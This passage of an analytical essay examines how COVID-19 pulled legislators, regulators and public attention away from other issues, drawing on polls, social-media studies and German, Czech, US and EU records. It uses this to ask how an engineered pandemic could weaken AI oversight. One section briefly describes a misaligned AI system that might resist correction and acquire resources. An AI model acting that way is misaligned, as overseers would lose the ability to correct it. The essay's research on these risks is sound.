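# How COVID-19 drew regulators and legislators away from other issues, and what an engineered pandemic could do to AI oversight

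## Why a crisis can reduce oversight of unrelated risks

Policy bandwidth is the limited attention, time and skilled staff that a government can divide among all issues. An emergency can use up so much of it that action on other issues falls, an effect that political scientists call crowding out. The COVID-19 pandemic of 2020–2022 strained the bandwidth of nearly every legislature and regulator at the same time. The work they stopped, and how soon they resumed it, is probably the best evidence of how an emergency affects the control of unrelated risks.

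Advanced artificial intelligence is one of those risks. AI oversight consists of the laws, agencies, evaluations and reporting duties that governments use to check advanced AI systems and their developers. Most of it is newer than COVID-19, so nobody has seen how it would fare in an emergency of that size. An engineered pandemic could plausibly be such an emergency. It would be caused by a pathogen that people deliberately modified or built, then released on purpose or by accident.

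### Many issues below, few at the top

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon traced the limit on attention to individual psychology. In *Human Nature in Politics*, Simon (1985) explained that the eyes and ears take in many pieces of information at once, but conscious attention handles them one at a time. Short-term memory holds about six familiar items. People can stretch the limit a little by switching between tasks, but over any short interval only a tiny fraction of what they know affects what they do. Simon's political example was the oil shock of the 1970s, when attention moved immediately from environmental problems to energy supply and public priorities stayed altered for years. Voters could shift their attention this way without changing their views on pollution.

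Organisations get round the bottleneck by dividing the work. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) applies Simon's distinction to government. Communities of specialists in committees or agencies, known as policy subsystems, handle most issues most of the time. This lets government work on thousands of issues at once, mostly making small changes. By contrast, in the United States, Congress as a whole and the president take up high-profile issues one at a time, or at most a few, and major change usually requires their involvement. Federal crime policy in the late 1960s is an example. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together, and Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968. Federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after which specialists again handled the issue.

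In Policy & Politics (2026), Jonathan Lewallen uses the term "serial shift" for the move from handling many issues at once to deciding one of them. Every decision requires that shift, and other issues wait while it lasts.

Better information does not remove the limit on policymakers' attention. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) point out in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that interest groups, think tanks and agencies all have reasons to supply policymakers with information, because withholding it gives competitors an advantage. Policymakers therefore have more than they can use. Simon remarked in 1971 that a wealth of information "creates a poverty of attention" (quoted by Jonaityte and Warglien in *Attention and Organizations*). In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner define agenda setting as the process of ranking that information and giving attention to some problems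 rather than others. The ranking can change suddenly, as it did when photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq came out. Policymakers already had plenty of information about problems there but had treated it as irrelevant. During a crisis, a regulator's staff can likewise keep writing accurate warnings about other risks while nobody with the power to act reads them.

Policy subsystems compete with one another only when they need something from the legislature as a whole or from political leaders, such as a floor vote or backing for a major reform. A crisis occupies both, so the competition becomes severe. *What has happened and what has not happened* (Knill and Steinebach, 2022) adds that some policy areas have an advantage because they are "crisis-proximate", meaning that their advocates can easily present them as relevant to managing the crisis. Unemployment benefits and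 industrial subsidies were in this position in 2020. Other areas are "crisis-remote", such as equal rights for same-sex couples. The theory predicts that crisis-remote areas will lose the competition, and in the German parliament they generally did. It allows for exceptions, since parties sometimes find it easier to compromise on an issue once it receives less attention.

If this account is right, routine work inside an established agency should survive a crisis fairly well, provided the agency keeps its staff. New legislation on subjects unrelated to the crisis should suffer most. A young field of regulation still has laws to pass and agencies to set up, so it needs decisions from top officials and legislators more often than an old one, and a crisis should harm it more.

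### What the pandemic demanded

Chinese authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan at the end of December 2019. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. *Quantifying Policy Responses to a Global Emergency* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2020) examines governments' responses through 37,725 policy documents from 114 countries, published between 2 January and 26 May 2020. About a fifth concerned COVID-19. In January and February, about 90 percent of the COVID-19 documents dealt with health and science. From early March, a growing share dealt with the economy and society, as governments closed schools and businesses and then had to support people who had lost their income.

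The total number of documents in these data stayed close to 280 a day while the number about COVID-19 grew roughly exponentially, so COVID-19 documents must have displaced others. The mix of fields among the other documents stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the displacement in those months affected many fields. The evidence is indirect, because the collection includes think tanks and intergovernmental organisations and measures what institutions wrote rather than what they decided. It also leaves out mainland China.

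Moving attention to the emergency may well have been the right choice. In the same study, countries that had devoted a larger share of their documents to COVID-19 before deaths began to mount had fewer deaths over the next 30 days. Gao and colleagues report this as a correlation across 59 countries and do not claim it is causal. Still, the benefits of a fast response have to be weighed against the loss of oversight elsewhere.

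The demands on governments continued after the first wave. Britain and the United States authorised their first vaccines in December 2020, and in 2021 governments carried out mass vaccination and recovery spending. The Delta variant brought new waves of infection that year, and Omicron followed from November. The World Health Organization ended the international emergency in May 2023. Over more than three years, governments faced a series of tasks that each required different ministries and skills.

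### Four causes that look alike

Suppose a regulator inspected 1,000 factories in 2019 and 400 in 2020. Senior officials may have been too busy with the emergency to set priorities, approve cases or ask why inspections were falling. Inspectors may have left their usual work to help with the emergency. Closed borders, quarantine rules or the danger of infection may have kept inspectors who were available and willing out of the factories. Or the government may have told them to inspect less, either to spare companies a burden in a bad year or because it wanted lighter regulation anyway. The annual statistics would show the same 60 percent fall in every case. Strictly speaking, only the first two causes, the loss of attention and the loss of staff, are crowding out.

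| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Relevance to AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Attention moved | Decisions that need senior approval stall while routine work goes on | High: new rules and decisions to intervene both need senior people |
| Staff reassigned | Transfer records; output falls most in the units that lent people | Depends on whether the emergency needs the same skills |
| No travel or entry | Site visits fall while desk work holds up; visits recover as borders open | Low for testing models and reading reports, higher for data centres |
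| Rules relaxed on purpose | A published waiver, order or change of enforcement policy | Possible, but as a political choice that the crisis may only have made easier |

How well the lost inspections of 2020 indicate the danger to AI oversight depends on what caused them. An evaluator can test an AI model over a network connection, and a developer can send documents and incident reports from anywhere. If closed borders caused most of the losses, the 2020 figures exaggerate the danger to AI oversight. If reassigned staff and distracted leaders caused most of them, the figures are a much better guide, because remote access is of little use without people to use it. Some AI oversight does require physical presence, such as counting the chips in a data centre or running evaluations with material too sensitive to leave a secure room.

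These problems also need different remedies. A rule that protects specialist staff from transfer would help against reassignment, but it would not stop a minister from suspending reporting duties.

In real cases, the causes combine. When a travel ban leaves inspectors idle, their managers lend them to the emergency response. When infection makes a legislature meet less often, competition among issues for the remaining hours gets worse. It will often be impossible to divide the loss of oversight exactly among the four causes, so an honest estimate gives a range.

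### What a fair measurement needs

To show that the pandemic reduced oversight, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so they use a pre-crisis baseline instead. 2019 alone would be a poor baseline because it may have been an unusual year. Knill and Steinebach used the average for 2016 to 2019.

Many studies measure agenda share, the percentage of all proposals, questions or debates in a period that concern a given policy area. Shares add up to 100 percent, so some must fall when others rise, even if no work has been dropped. For example, if 20 of a parliament's 200 proposals concern one area, its share is 10 percent. If the parliament adds 50 emergency proposals, that share falls to 8 percent, although all 20 proposals remain. A fair account therefore gives counts alongside shares. It also gives the starting level,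 because a three-point rise doubles a share of 3 percent but increases a share of 15 percent by only a fifth.

Policy also varies from year to year without any crisis, and the variation is wilder than one might expect. In the simplest model of policymaking, this year's policy is last year's plus a small random adjustment:

P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t)

Here P(t) is policy in year t and e(t) is the adjustment. If this equation fully described policy change, a chart of many yearly changes would form a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner plotted the annual percentage changes in categories of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003 and found a tall peak near zero and far more extreme values than a bell curve would have. Most categories barely change in a given year, and a few change enormously. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this pattern to policymakers giving most subjects little attention, then suddenly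 turning to one. Because large changes also happen without a pandemic, a steep fall in one policy area in 2020 is weak evidence of a pandemic effect. Knill and Steinebach therefore used records going back to the 1970s to calculate how far each area's share normally strays from its average over the previous four years, then checked whether the pandemic shift was larger.

The pandemic's effect also has to be separated from that of other events in those years. The United States held a presidential election in November 2020 and changed administrations two months later, and a new administration brings its own enforcement priorities. Britain spent 2020 negotiating its future relationship with the European Union, which took up the time of the same ministers and officials. A legislature may also have finished a major reform just before the crisis and had little left to do on the subject. Knill and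 Steinebach tested for this by leaving out areas that had received unusually high attention before 2020. Interest in a problem can also fade on its own, as Anthony Downs argued in describing the issue-attention cycle. The most convincing studies would add a comparison group, for example by comparing two similar regulators when only one had to give up staff.

Finally, some losses last longer than others. Missed work can remain due and form a backlog, as a legally required inspection does. A proposal that missed its moment may never come back unless there is a rebound, in which the issue gets enough extra attention after the crisis to make up for what it lost. Only data from the years afterwards can show which of these happened.

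### Why AI researchers ask

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the two theses behind most of the concern about misalignment. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A capable misaligned system might therefore resist correction, and safety would depend on people noticing the problem early and having the authority to act. Even a pandemic that came nowhere near ending civilisation could, for a year or two, leave fewer people testing models and fewer leaders free to respond to the results.

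Toby Ord, a philosopher, describes indirect dangers of this kind as existential risk factors in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* entry, which cites the book, defines them as factors that raise the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Ord's leading example is war between great powers. He put total existential risk over the next century at about one in six and thought that removing the prospect of such a war might eliminate as much as a tenth of that risk, which is more than one percentage point. The same method, comparing the risk with and without the factor, can be applied to a pandemic's effect on the probability of an AI catastrophe. A pandemic could in principle lower that probability, since it might slow AI developers more than it slows the people checking on them.

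Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" picture of AI catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative picture, smaller disruptions from AI build up and reinforce one another, and economic and political institutions lose their resilience until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Because the accumulating disruptions all come from AI, a pandemic with some other origin fits only as an outside stress or as the final shock. A pandemic engineered with AI could itself be one of the disruptions. Her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, includes private laboratories with little expertise using AI to develop deadlier pathogens. She does not try to say where the critical thresholds lie or how likely such a collapse is.

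The closest published arguments mostly concern how AI could worsen other dangers, not how other dangers could worsen the risk from AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) treats present-day AI as something that could make other existential risks worse. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential governing the drivers of global and existential catastrophes* (2023) identifies ten of 302 catalogued hazards as capable of escalating globally, and names AI and climate change as processes that could create or amplify other hazards. The essay *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* uses COVID-19 as an analogy for AI, arguing that most institutions failed to use the warning time they had in 2020 and might fail again if AI advances gradually. This literature has no standard statement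 of the claim that a pandemic would crowd out AI oversight and so raise the risk from misaligned systems, though someone may well have made it in passing. The claim combines Ord's concept with Simon's account of attention, and the strength of the argument depends on how much oversight governments lost in 2020 and for how long.

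## Public and media attention: what fell and what did not

Public attention moved to COVID-19 within weeks in early 2020. In 1972, the American economist Anthony Downs had described how such attention usually rises and falls in what he called the issue-attention cycle, using ecology as his example. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, experts know about a problem but the public takes little notice. In the second, some event alarms the public and makes people euphorically enthusiastic about solving the problem. In the third, they gradually realise what significant progress would cost, and in the fourth, their interest declines. In the last, the post-problem stage, the issue enters what Downs called, as Cahn quotes him, "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

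### How long COVID-19 held the public's attention

The polling firm Ipsos has asked people in Britain since 1974 to name the most important issues facing the country. In April 2020, 85 percent named the coronavirus, up from 5 percent in February. According to Ipsos' *Issues Index* (2020), no issue had risen so fast since the series began. Over the same two months, mentions of the environment fell by 16 percentage points and mentions of crime by 13.

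Ipsos MORI's *Issues Index* (2021) put the coronavirus at 49 percent a year later. Ipsos' *Issues Index April 2022* (2022) put it at 9 percent, close to where it had started.

| Percentage of British adults naming the issue | Feb 2020 | Apr 2020 | Apr 2021 | Apr 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus or pandemics | 5 | 85 | 49 | 9 |
| Economy | 17 | 35 | 30 | 29 |
| Health service | 44 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
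| Environment and climate change | 25 | 9 | 18 | 13 |

Peak salience for COVID-19 lasted roughly a year in Britain, if it means that about half the public or more named the pandemic as an issue. The British figures are snapshots, so they may miss dips and returns between polls. Figures from other countries look similar. In an Ipsos survey of nearly 20,000 adults worldwide, reported by Statista (2022), half named the pandemic as a chief concern in January 2021 and 12 percent did in September 2022. Governments were still working on COVID-19 long after most people had stopped naming it as a concern.

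Public attention to the pandemic fits Downs's cycle only loosely. The polls show no sign of euphoric enthusiasm, and interest fell while vaccination was making infection much less dangerous. People may have lost interest because the danger fell, rather than because they were bored or discouraged by what solving the problem would take.

Public attention can move straight from one crisis to the next. Attention to the environment had recovered about half of its loss by April 2021, but a year later it had fallen again. By then, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ipsos found that 32 percent of people named inflation and 19 percent named defence, foreign affairs or terrorism.

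Mentions of the health service also fell by 16 points at the start of the pandemic, though people can hardly have stopped caring about hospitals. Presumably many thought "coronavirus" covered it. This kind of poll measures which issues come to mind first, so a fall in mentions does not show that concern has gone.

For an issue that needs new institutions, when it loses attention may matter as much as how much it loses. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* tested Downs's idea against records of government organisation and found that organisational activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. Critics of Downs have added that new institutions can keep attention on an issue after the first interest fades. An issue whose peak coincides with a pandemic may therefore miss its best chance of getting an agency that would have kept attention on it.

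### Attention and worry

The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a finite pool of worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. A more modest claim is that people have a finite pool of attention, so when they give more attention to one threat, they give less to others, however worried they are about them. People who have only looked away from an issue may still support action on it when asked, and may return to it quickly. If they have stopped worrying about it, politicians have less reason to act even after the crisis.

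Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested both ideas in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. They surveyed people in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China about which threats they were paying attention to and worrying about, and tracked Twitter and the news over the same months. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Repeated surveys of a large American sample gave the same result. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, and the belief that they are related explained only part of this, so anxiety about one danger may spread to others.

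*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in Britain. The researchers surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Because they compared the same people, a change in the mix of respondents could not have produced the result. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change is did not change significantly. On the fourth, people rated the threat to themselves and their families 0.10 points lower on a five-point scale, a very small shift of about a tenth of the typical spread in answers. Agreement that climate change is real and caused by humans rose slightly. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. When asked about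 the UK alone, nearly equal shares chose each.

Earlier research by Whitmarsh and Weber found that the 2008 recession did displace concern about climate change, partly by making people doubt that the problem was real or severe. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had since become a permanent worry for many people. If familiarity protected that concern, newer ones, including concern about the risks of advanced AI, might be displaced more easily.

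Attention to climate change, however, fell. The same team analysed almost 124 million tweets sent from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by 56 percent, from 0.145 percent in the year to February 2020 to 0.064 percent from March to August. The share was lower in every month after the outbreak than in any month before it. Extra tweets on other subjects could explain the whole drop only if total traffic had more than doubled. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss because the earlier year included the youth climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and Australia's wildfires.

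The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh looked at similar data and reached the opposite conclusion about worry. *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022) summarises their study of nearly 19 million tweets mentioning climate change. The number of these tweets fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although by 2021 Twitter had more users and there were more climate disasters to discuss. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer climate tweets, and the tweets expressed less fear and anger. This held after Smirnov and Hsieh controlled for media coverage, natural disasters and politics. They read it as support for the finite pool of worry.

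The tweet counts are good evidence that attention fell, and better evidence than shares. They are much weaker evidence about worry, because people can worry about a subject without tweeting about it. The calmer tone is also inconclusive. If the most anxious users had switched to tweeting about COVID-19, the remaining climate tweets would have been calmer on average even if nobody had become less afraid.

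The British survey has a different weakness, because people can keep believing that climate change is serious without worrying about it day to day. Evensen and colleagues recommend adding measures of emotion in future work. Sisco and colleagues asked about worry directly, so their result deserves the most weight. It also makes sense of the polls, in which people no longer thought of the environment first but had not changed their minds about climate change. In April 2020 only 9 percent of British adults named the environment as an important issue, yet two months later most of Evensen's panel thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19.

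### What people drop when a crisis begins

Tweet totals cannot show whether the same people changed the subject or new people joined in. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) followed individual users of the social network Bluesky through a later shock, the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel that began on 28 February 2026. The researchers used an AI model to sort 91 million English-language posts into five subjects, then counted 645.5 million reposts between September 2025 and August 2026. Reposting is a fair sign of attention, since users choose what to pass on.

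In the first three months of the conflict, its share of the average user's reposts grew by 2.2 percentage points, while the share going to politics other than the three wars in the study fell by 3.9 points. Attention to the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians rose slightly, because users tended to follow it together with the new one. Attention to the war in Ukraine fell by less than a tenth of a point on average. The pattern was similar in 2020. Kalashi and colleagues report that Sisco found less attention to terrorism and climate change that year, and more to unemployment and the economy. Attention shifted from remote issues to those close to the crisis, as Knill and Steinebach's distinction between crisis-proximate and crisis-remote areas would predict.

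Debate about how to regulate AI would presumably belong to "other politics", the category that lost most. Over the next three months, the conflict lost 1.7 of the 2.2 points it had gained, but other politics did not recover. It fell another half point, while non-political subjects gained 2.4. Some of the loss was probably due to fatigue with politics in general, because non-political posts had gained from the start and the new conflict cannot account for the whole loss.

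The total amount of attention was not entirely fixed either. People who reposted more about the new conflict often reposted more about their existing interests too, so the share of reposts about those interests fell further than the number. Users who already followed a war changed their habits most. Among those with an established interest in Ukraine, 86 percent changed their mix of subjects more when the conflict began than they had over the previous three months, compared with 43 percent of all users. They were also the most likely to return, and 73 percent had moved back towards their old mix by the summer. Bluesky users do not represent the general public, but the study gives some reason to expect that committed followers of an issue will come back to it and that casual ones may not.

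### When less coverage means less action

Changes in public and media attention matter mainly if they affect what governments do. This effect is hard to show because governments and journalists both respond more to serious problems, so coverage and government action would rise together even if neither affected the other.

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines how competing news affects disaster relief. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. A year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered a similar storm in India, and its victims did receive relief. The competing news was unrelated to how badly either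 group needed help.

Eisensee and Strömberg turned this accident into a test using 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. They measured competing news by the dates of the Olympic Games and by "news pressure", the number of minutes that a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three stories. In simplified form, their model has two equations:

news = b₁ × news pressure + b₂ × Olympics + controls + w

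relief = a × news + controls + e

Here news is 1 if the networks covered a disaster and 0 if they did not, and relief is 1 if the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance helped. The terms w and e stand for unobserved factors, such as suffering that the death toll does not capture. The controls include the country, the type of disaster, the month and the year. The first equation predicts how likely coverage was, given what else was in the news. The second uses this predicted coverage, in place of actual coverage, to explain relief. The estimate of a is causal if competing news affects relief decisions only by reducing coverage of the disaster.

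When the top three news stories took up an extra 2.4 minutes, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by about 3. These were large drops, since the networks covered only about a tenth of all disasters and the government helped in about a fifth. Dividing the second drop by the first suggests that, for disasters that lost coverage to other news, the loss lowered the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. The full calculation gives about 70, with a wide margin of error.

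Eisensee and Strömberg also expressed the effect in deaths. In their model, the chance of relief falls by 0.0078 for each extra minute of news pressure and rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number killed. News pressure varied by 9.77 minutes between its lowest and highest values. For a disaster at the busiest time to have the same chance of relief as one at the quietest, its death toll would have to be larger by a factor of

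exp(0.0078 × 9.77 / 0.0442) ≈ 5.6

During the Olympics, the figure was about three times that of an ordinary day.

The 70-point effect applies only to borderline cases, the disasters that reached the news only if little else was happening. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 points. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have brought American help regardless of what else was in the news, and many small floods would not have brought it in any case. For AI oversight, this suggests that regulators would still carry out duties fixed by law without publicity, but would be less likely to act when a decision could go either way, such as whether to open an investigation.

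Some hazards also get much less coverage than others. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill about 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that killed one. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign media still favour earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme heat or cold. A danger that builds up slowly, with no single dramatic day, tends to get less coverage even when no other crisis is competing for attention.

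The main threat to the relief study's findings is that a major event might distract officials as well as journalists. Eisensee and Strömberg checked for this by leaving out the Olympics that caused political disputes, such as those of 1980 and 1984, and separately by dropping the third of cases with the heaviest competing news. The estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed. But a pandemic distracts both groups, so these results describe only the part of the damage that comes through the media. They don't cover the damage from officials neglecting other issues, which may well be larger.

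### Acting while nobody is watching

Politicians can also time their actions to coincide with a distraction. On 11 September 2001, a British government adviser, Jo Moore, sent her superiors a memo calling it "a very good day" to release any news the government hoped to bury. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, describes a systematic test she ran with Ruben Durante. From 2001 to 2011, Israel attacked Palestinian targets on 53.2 percent of the days just before major American political and sporting events, compared with 38.7 percent of other days. The pattern held only for operations with heavy weapons, which were more likely to kill civilians and attract bad publicity, and not for urgent targeted killings, which the army would not postpone.

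American presidents seem to do something similar with executive orders, which need no vote in Congress. Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, studied every order signed from 1979 to 2016. The president was 2.3 percentage points more likely to sign an order, from a base of 10 percent, when the following day had an extra five minutes of news pressure. This pattern appeared only when the opposing party controlled Congress and could be expected to object.

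In both cases, the timing followed only predictable events. Earthquakes, terrorist attacks and mass shootings also filled the news, but presidents did not sign more orders around them. A new pandemic would be a surprise at first, so this research gives no reason to expect a rush of unpopular orders in the opening days. But after a month or two, everyone would know that the pandemic would dominate the news for some time, and politicians could plan accordingly.

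Unexpected events still affect decisions that are already scheduled. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018), in *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, studied House votes on 1,525 bills around 200 US natural disasters. The evening news spent about 0.6 fewer minutes on politics on the day a disaster struck, and coverage returned to normal after about three days. On the day of the disaster and the day after, the link between members' votes and their donors' positions became more than twice as strong, even for members whose states the disaster had not touched.

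Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, added an estimate of what voters wanted, based on the political donations of people in each district. They examined 666 House votes from 2005 to 2018. In ordinary times, an extra $11,000 from groups opposed to the district's position was associated with an 8.3-point increase in votes against that position. Just after a disaster, mass shooting or terrorist attack, the increase was 20.8 points. Neither team can say how far donations buy votes, since groups also give money to politicians who already agree with them, but the link between donations and votes did change with the news. The teams disagree about whether party leaders take advantage of these periods. Balles and colleagues found signs that the majority party moved contested bills forward after a shock when government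 was divided, while Kaplan and colleagues found no such rescheduling.

These results are hard to scale up to a pandemic because they come from distractions of a few days, while COVID-19 dominated public concern for about a year. The effect might last correspondingly longer, or it might weaken as newsrooms began to cover other subjects again. Votes also stay on the record, and an opponent can bring them up at the next election.

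Publicity can change politicians' positions on bills that affect the technology industry. *Political economy of attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2025) describes two bills in the US Congress on internet copyright. While few people had heard of them, campaign donations predicted politicians' positions well. After an online protest made the bills widely known, many politicians changed sides. The public pays little attention to most technical regulation even in normal times, so a pandemic could not reduce that attention much. But it could make such a protest much harder to start.

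## Legislative time: which proposals lost their place

A legislature has a limited number of sitting days, committee hours and drafting staff. If an emergency takes up much of this capacity, parliamentary records should show which other subjects got less time.

Knill and Steinebach looked for crowding out in Germany because its strong civil service and well-developed committees should help it handle many subjects at once. They argued that if crowding out appeared there, it should appear in other advanced democracies too. They sorted the 375 proposals submitted to the German parliament from January 2020 to February 2021 into 20 policy areas. The sponsors of 85 proposals, or 23 percent, gave the pandemic as a justification. One of these proposals let companies in financial trouble because of COVID-19 keep trading, and another cut value added tax from 19 to 16 percent.

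For each area, Knill and Steinebach compared agenda share in the pandemic with the average for 2016–2019:

relative change = (pandemic share − earlier share) / earlier share × 100

A rise from 3 to 6 percent of the agenda is thus a gain of 100 percent. The areas that changed most were:

| Largest gains | Change | Largest losses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic commerce | +252% | Immigration | −70% |
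| Agriculture | +41% | International affairs | −29% |
| Education | +38% | Civil rights | −27% |
| Government operations | +32% | Technology | −26% |
| Social welfare | +24% | Environment | −24% |

Health is not among the policy areas that gained, because the government took most health measures by executive order after parliament declared an emergency. Germany's 16 states imposed most of the restrictions on civil liberties.

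Areas with more COVID-19 proposals gained more agenda share, and each additional proposal was associated with a relative change in share about seven percentage points higher. Some of this is arithmetic, since those proposals count toward the share. The correlation is good evidence of which areas gained, but weaker evidence that the pandemic caused the other areas' losses.

### How much Germany really lost

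Only five of the 20 areas moved further from their earlier average than usual. Knill and Steinebach single out domestic commerce, immigration and culture.

Technology is the area closest to AI, and its loss looks less serious when compared with its typical share of the agenda. From 2016 to 2019 it had at least 1.5 times that share, so a 26 percent fall still left it with at least 1.11 times (1.5 × 0.74). Civil rights and international affairs also stayed above their typical shares. When Knill and Steinebach left out all five areas with unusually high earlier attention, the link between COVID-19 proposals and agenda share was as large as before, but its p-value rose to 0.055, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

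A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer proposals. Parliament received 1,626 proposals between 2014 and February 2021, 375 of them during the pandemic. The annual rate rose from about 209 in 2014–2019 to about 321 in the pandemic months, or about 249 without the 85 COVID-19 proposals. An area's share therefore had to fall by roughly 35 percent before its yearly number of proposals fell, and only immigration's share fell that much.

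This comparison is rough because the parliamentary timetable affects the totals. Germany took almost six months to form a government after its 2017 election, which lowered the earlier average, and ministries tend to hurry bills through before the next election. Without the pandemic, 2020 might have been busier still. Immigration proposals may also have fallen for reasons other than lost attention, since Germany had passed a large package of migration laws in 2019 and closed borders reduced arrivals in 2020. The German evidence therefore points to a large shift towards business support and a real fall in immigration proposals, but not to a general collapse of other lawmaking.

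### Whether lost attention comes back

The pandemic was still going on when Knill and Steinebach wrote, so they looked for a rebound after four earlier economic crises: the 1982 and 1994 crises, the end of the dot-com boom in the early 2000s, and the financial crisis of 2008–2009. For each of 20 policy areas in each crisis, 80 cases in all, they compared the change in the area's agenda share during the crisis with how its share over the next four years differed from its long-run average.

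Knill and Steinebach found no general rebound, since the areas that lost most did not tend to have unusually high shares afterwards. They concluded that reforms neglected in a crisis may never happen.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the result. Suppose an area normally produces five proposals a year, falls to three for two years, and then returns to five. The area has recovered, even though it never rose above its normal level to make up for the four missing proposals. The German results are compatible with this kind of recovery. They also cannot show whether a later law achieved what a lost one would have. However, an additional check on the years around the next elections gave a slight indication that losing areas kept losing, and housing and education lost share in all four crises.

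Three areas did rebound strongly. Environmental policy lost almost its entire share in the 1982 crisis, then rose to more than twice its usual share after Germans became alarmed that air pollution was killing their forests. Energy lost 43 percent in the financial crisis, then also rose to more than twice its usual share after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 gave opponents of nuclear power an opportunity. Foreign trade recovered in the 1990s because Germany needed new agreements with post-Soviet states and had to adjust its laws to the European single market.

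Advocates of environmental and energy reform regained attention because of a new crisis in their field. AI legislation that lost its place during a pandemic might likewise have to wait for a serious AI accident to regain attention.

### Parliaments that found more time

Parliaments can also respond to an emergency by working more. Hájek (2023), in *Legislative Behaviour of MPs in the Czech Republic in Times of Covid-19*, found that bill proposals and recorded votes rose substantially in the Czech Republic, one of the worst-hit countries. Half of the proposals and a third of the votes concerned the pandemic. For other subjects to get as many proposals and votes as before, total proposals would have had to double and total votes to rise by half.

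The Czech lower house adopted 66 bills in 2019, 114 in 2020, 77 in 2021 and 63 in 2022 (Mansfeldova 2023, *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Interaction Between Government and Parliamentary Opposition*). If half of the bills adopted in 2020 concerned the pandemic, as half of the proposals did, then 57 would have dealt with other issues, about 14 percent fewer than in 2019.

Deputies managed this partly by meeting more often. Of the house's 117 meetings in the 2017–2021 term, 61 were extraordinary. Deputies also used a "state of legislative emergency", which removes the first reading of a bill and allows the house to limit speeches to five minutes. The Speaker declared it eleven times in that term, and no more than three times in earlier terms. Mansfeldova warns that the speed left too little time for scrutiny and in some cases led to lawsuits. A parliament can thus keep up its output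 while examining each law less carefully, so a count of laws doesn't show how closely they were examined.

Some of the Czech laws were major and had little to do with COVID-19. In 2020 the ruling party, ANO, joined the main opposition party to pass a controversial income tax cut that ANO's coalition partner opposed. An election was approaching, and both parties wanted the reform. But a tax cut in a recession is easier to present as relevant to the crisis than most other reforms.

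The US Congress postponed much of its work until late in its term. It passed 344 laws in 2019 and 2020, 44 percent of them in the last two months, the highest proportion since at least 1973–74, according to the Pew Research Center. It still passed laws that had little to do with the pandemic, such as the Great American Outdoors Act of August 2020, which funded repairs in national parks. In June 2022 it passed its first major gun safety law in almost 30 years, a month after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Like Germany's environmental and energy reforms, the gun law followed a shock in its own field.

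### What the European Commission postponed

The European Commission proposes nearly all EU laws, and its annual work programme sets a date for each major initiative. The Commission adopted the 2020 programme in January and revised it on 27 May. By then it had taken 291 decisions and other measures since the crisis began, almost none of them planned.

The European Commission's *Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020* (2020) sets the old dates beside the new ones. It contains 94 new initiatives if combined entries with separate dates count separately:

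| Position on 27 May 2020 | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Already adopted | 23 |
| Original date kept | 39 |
| Delayed within 2020 | 20 |
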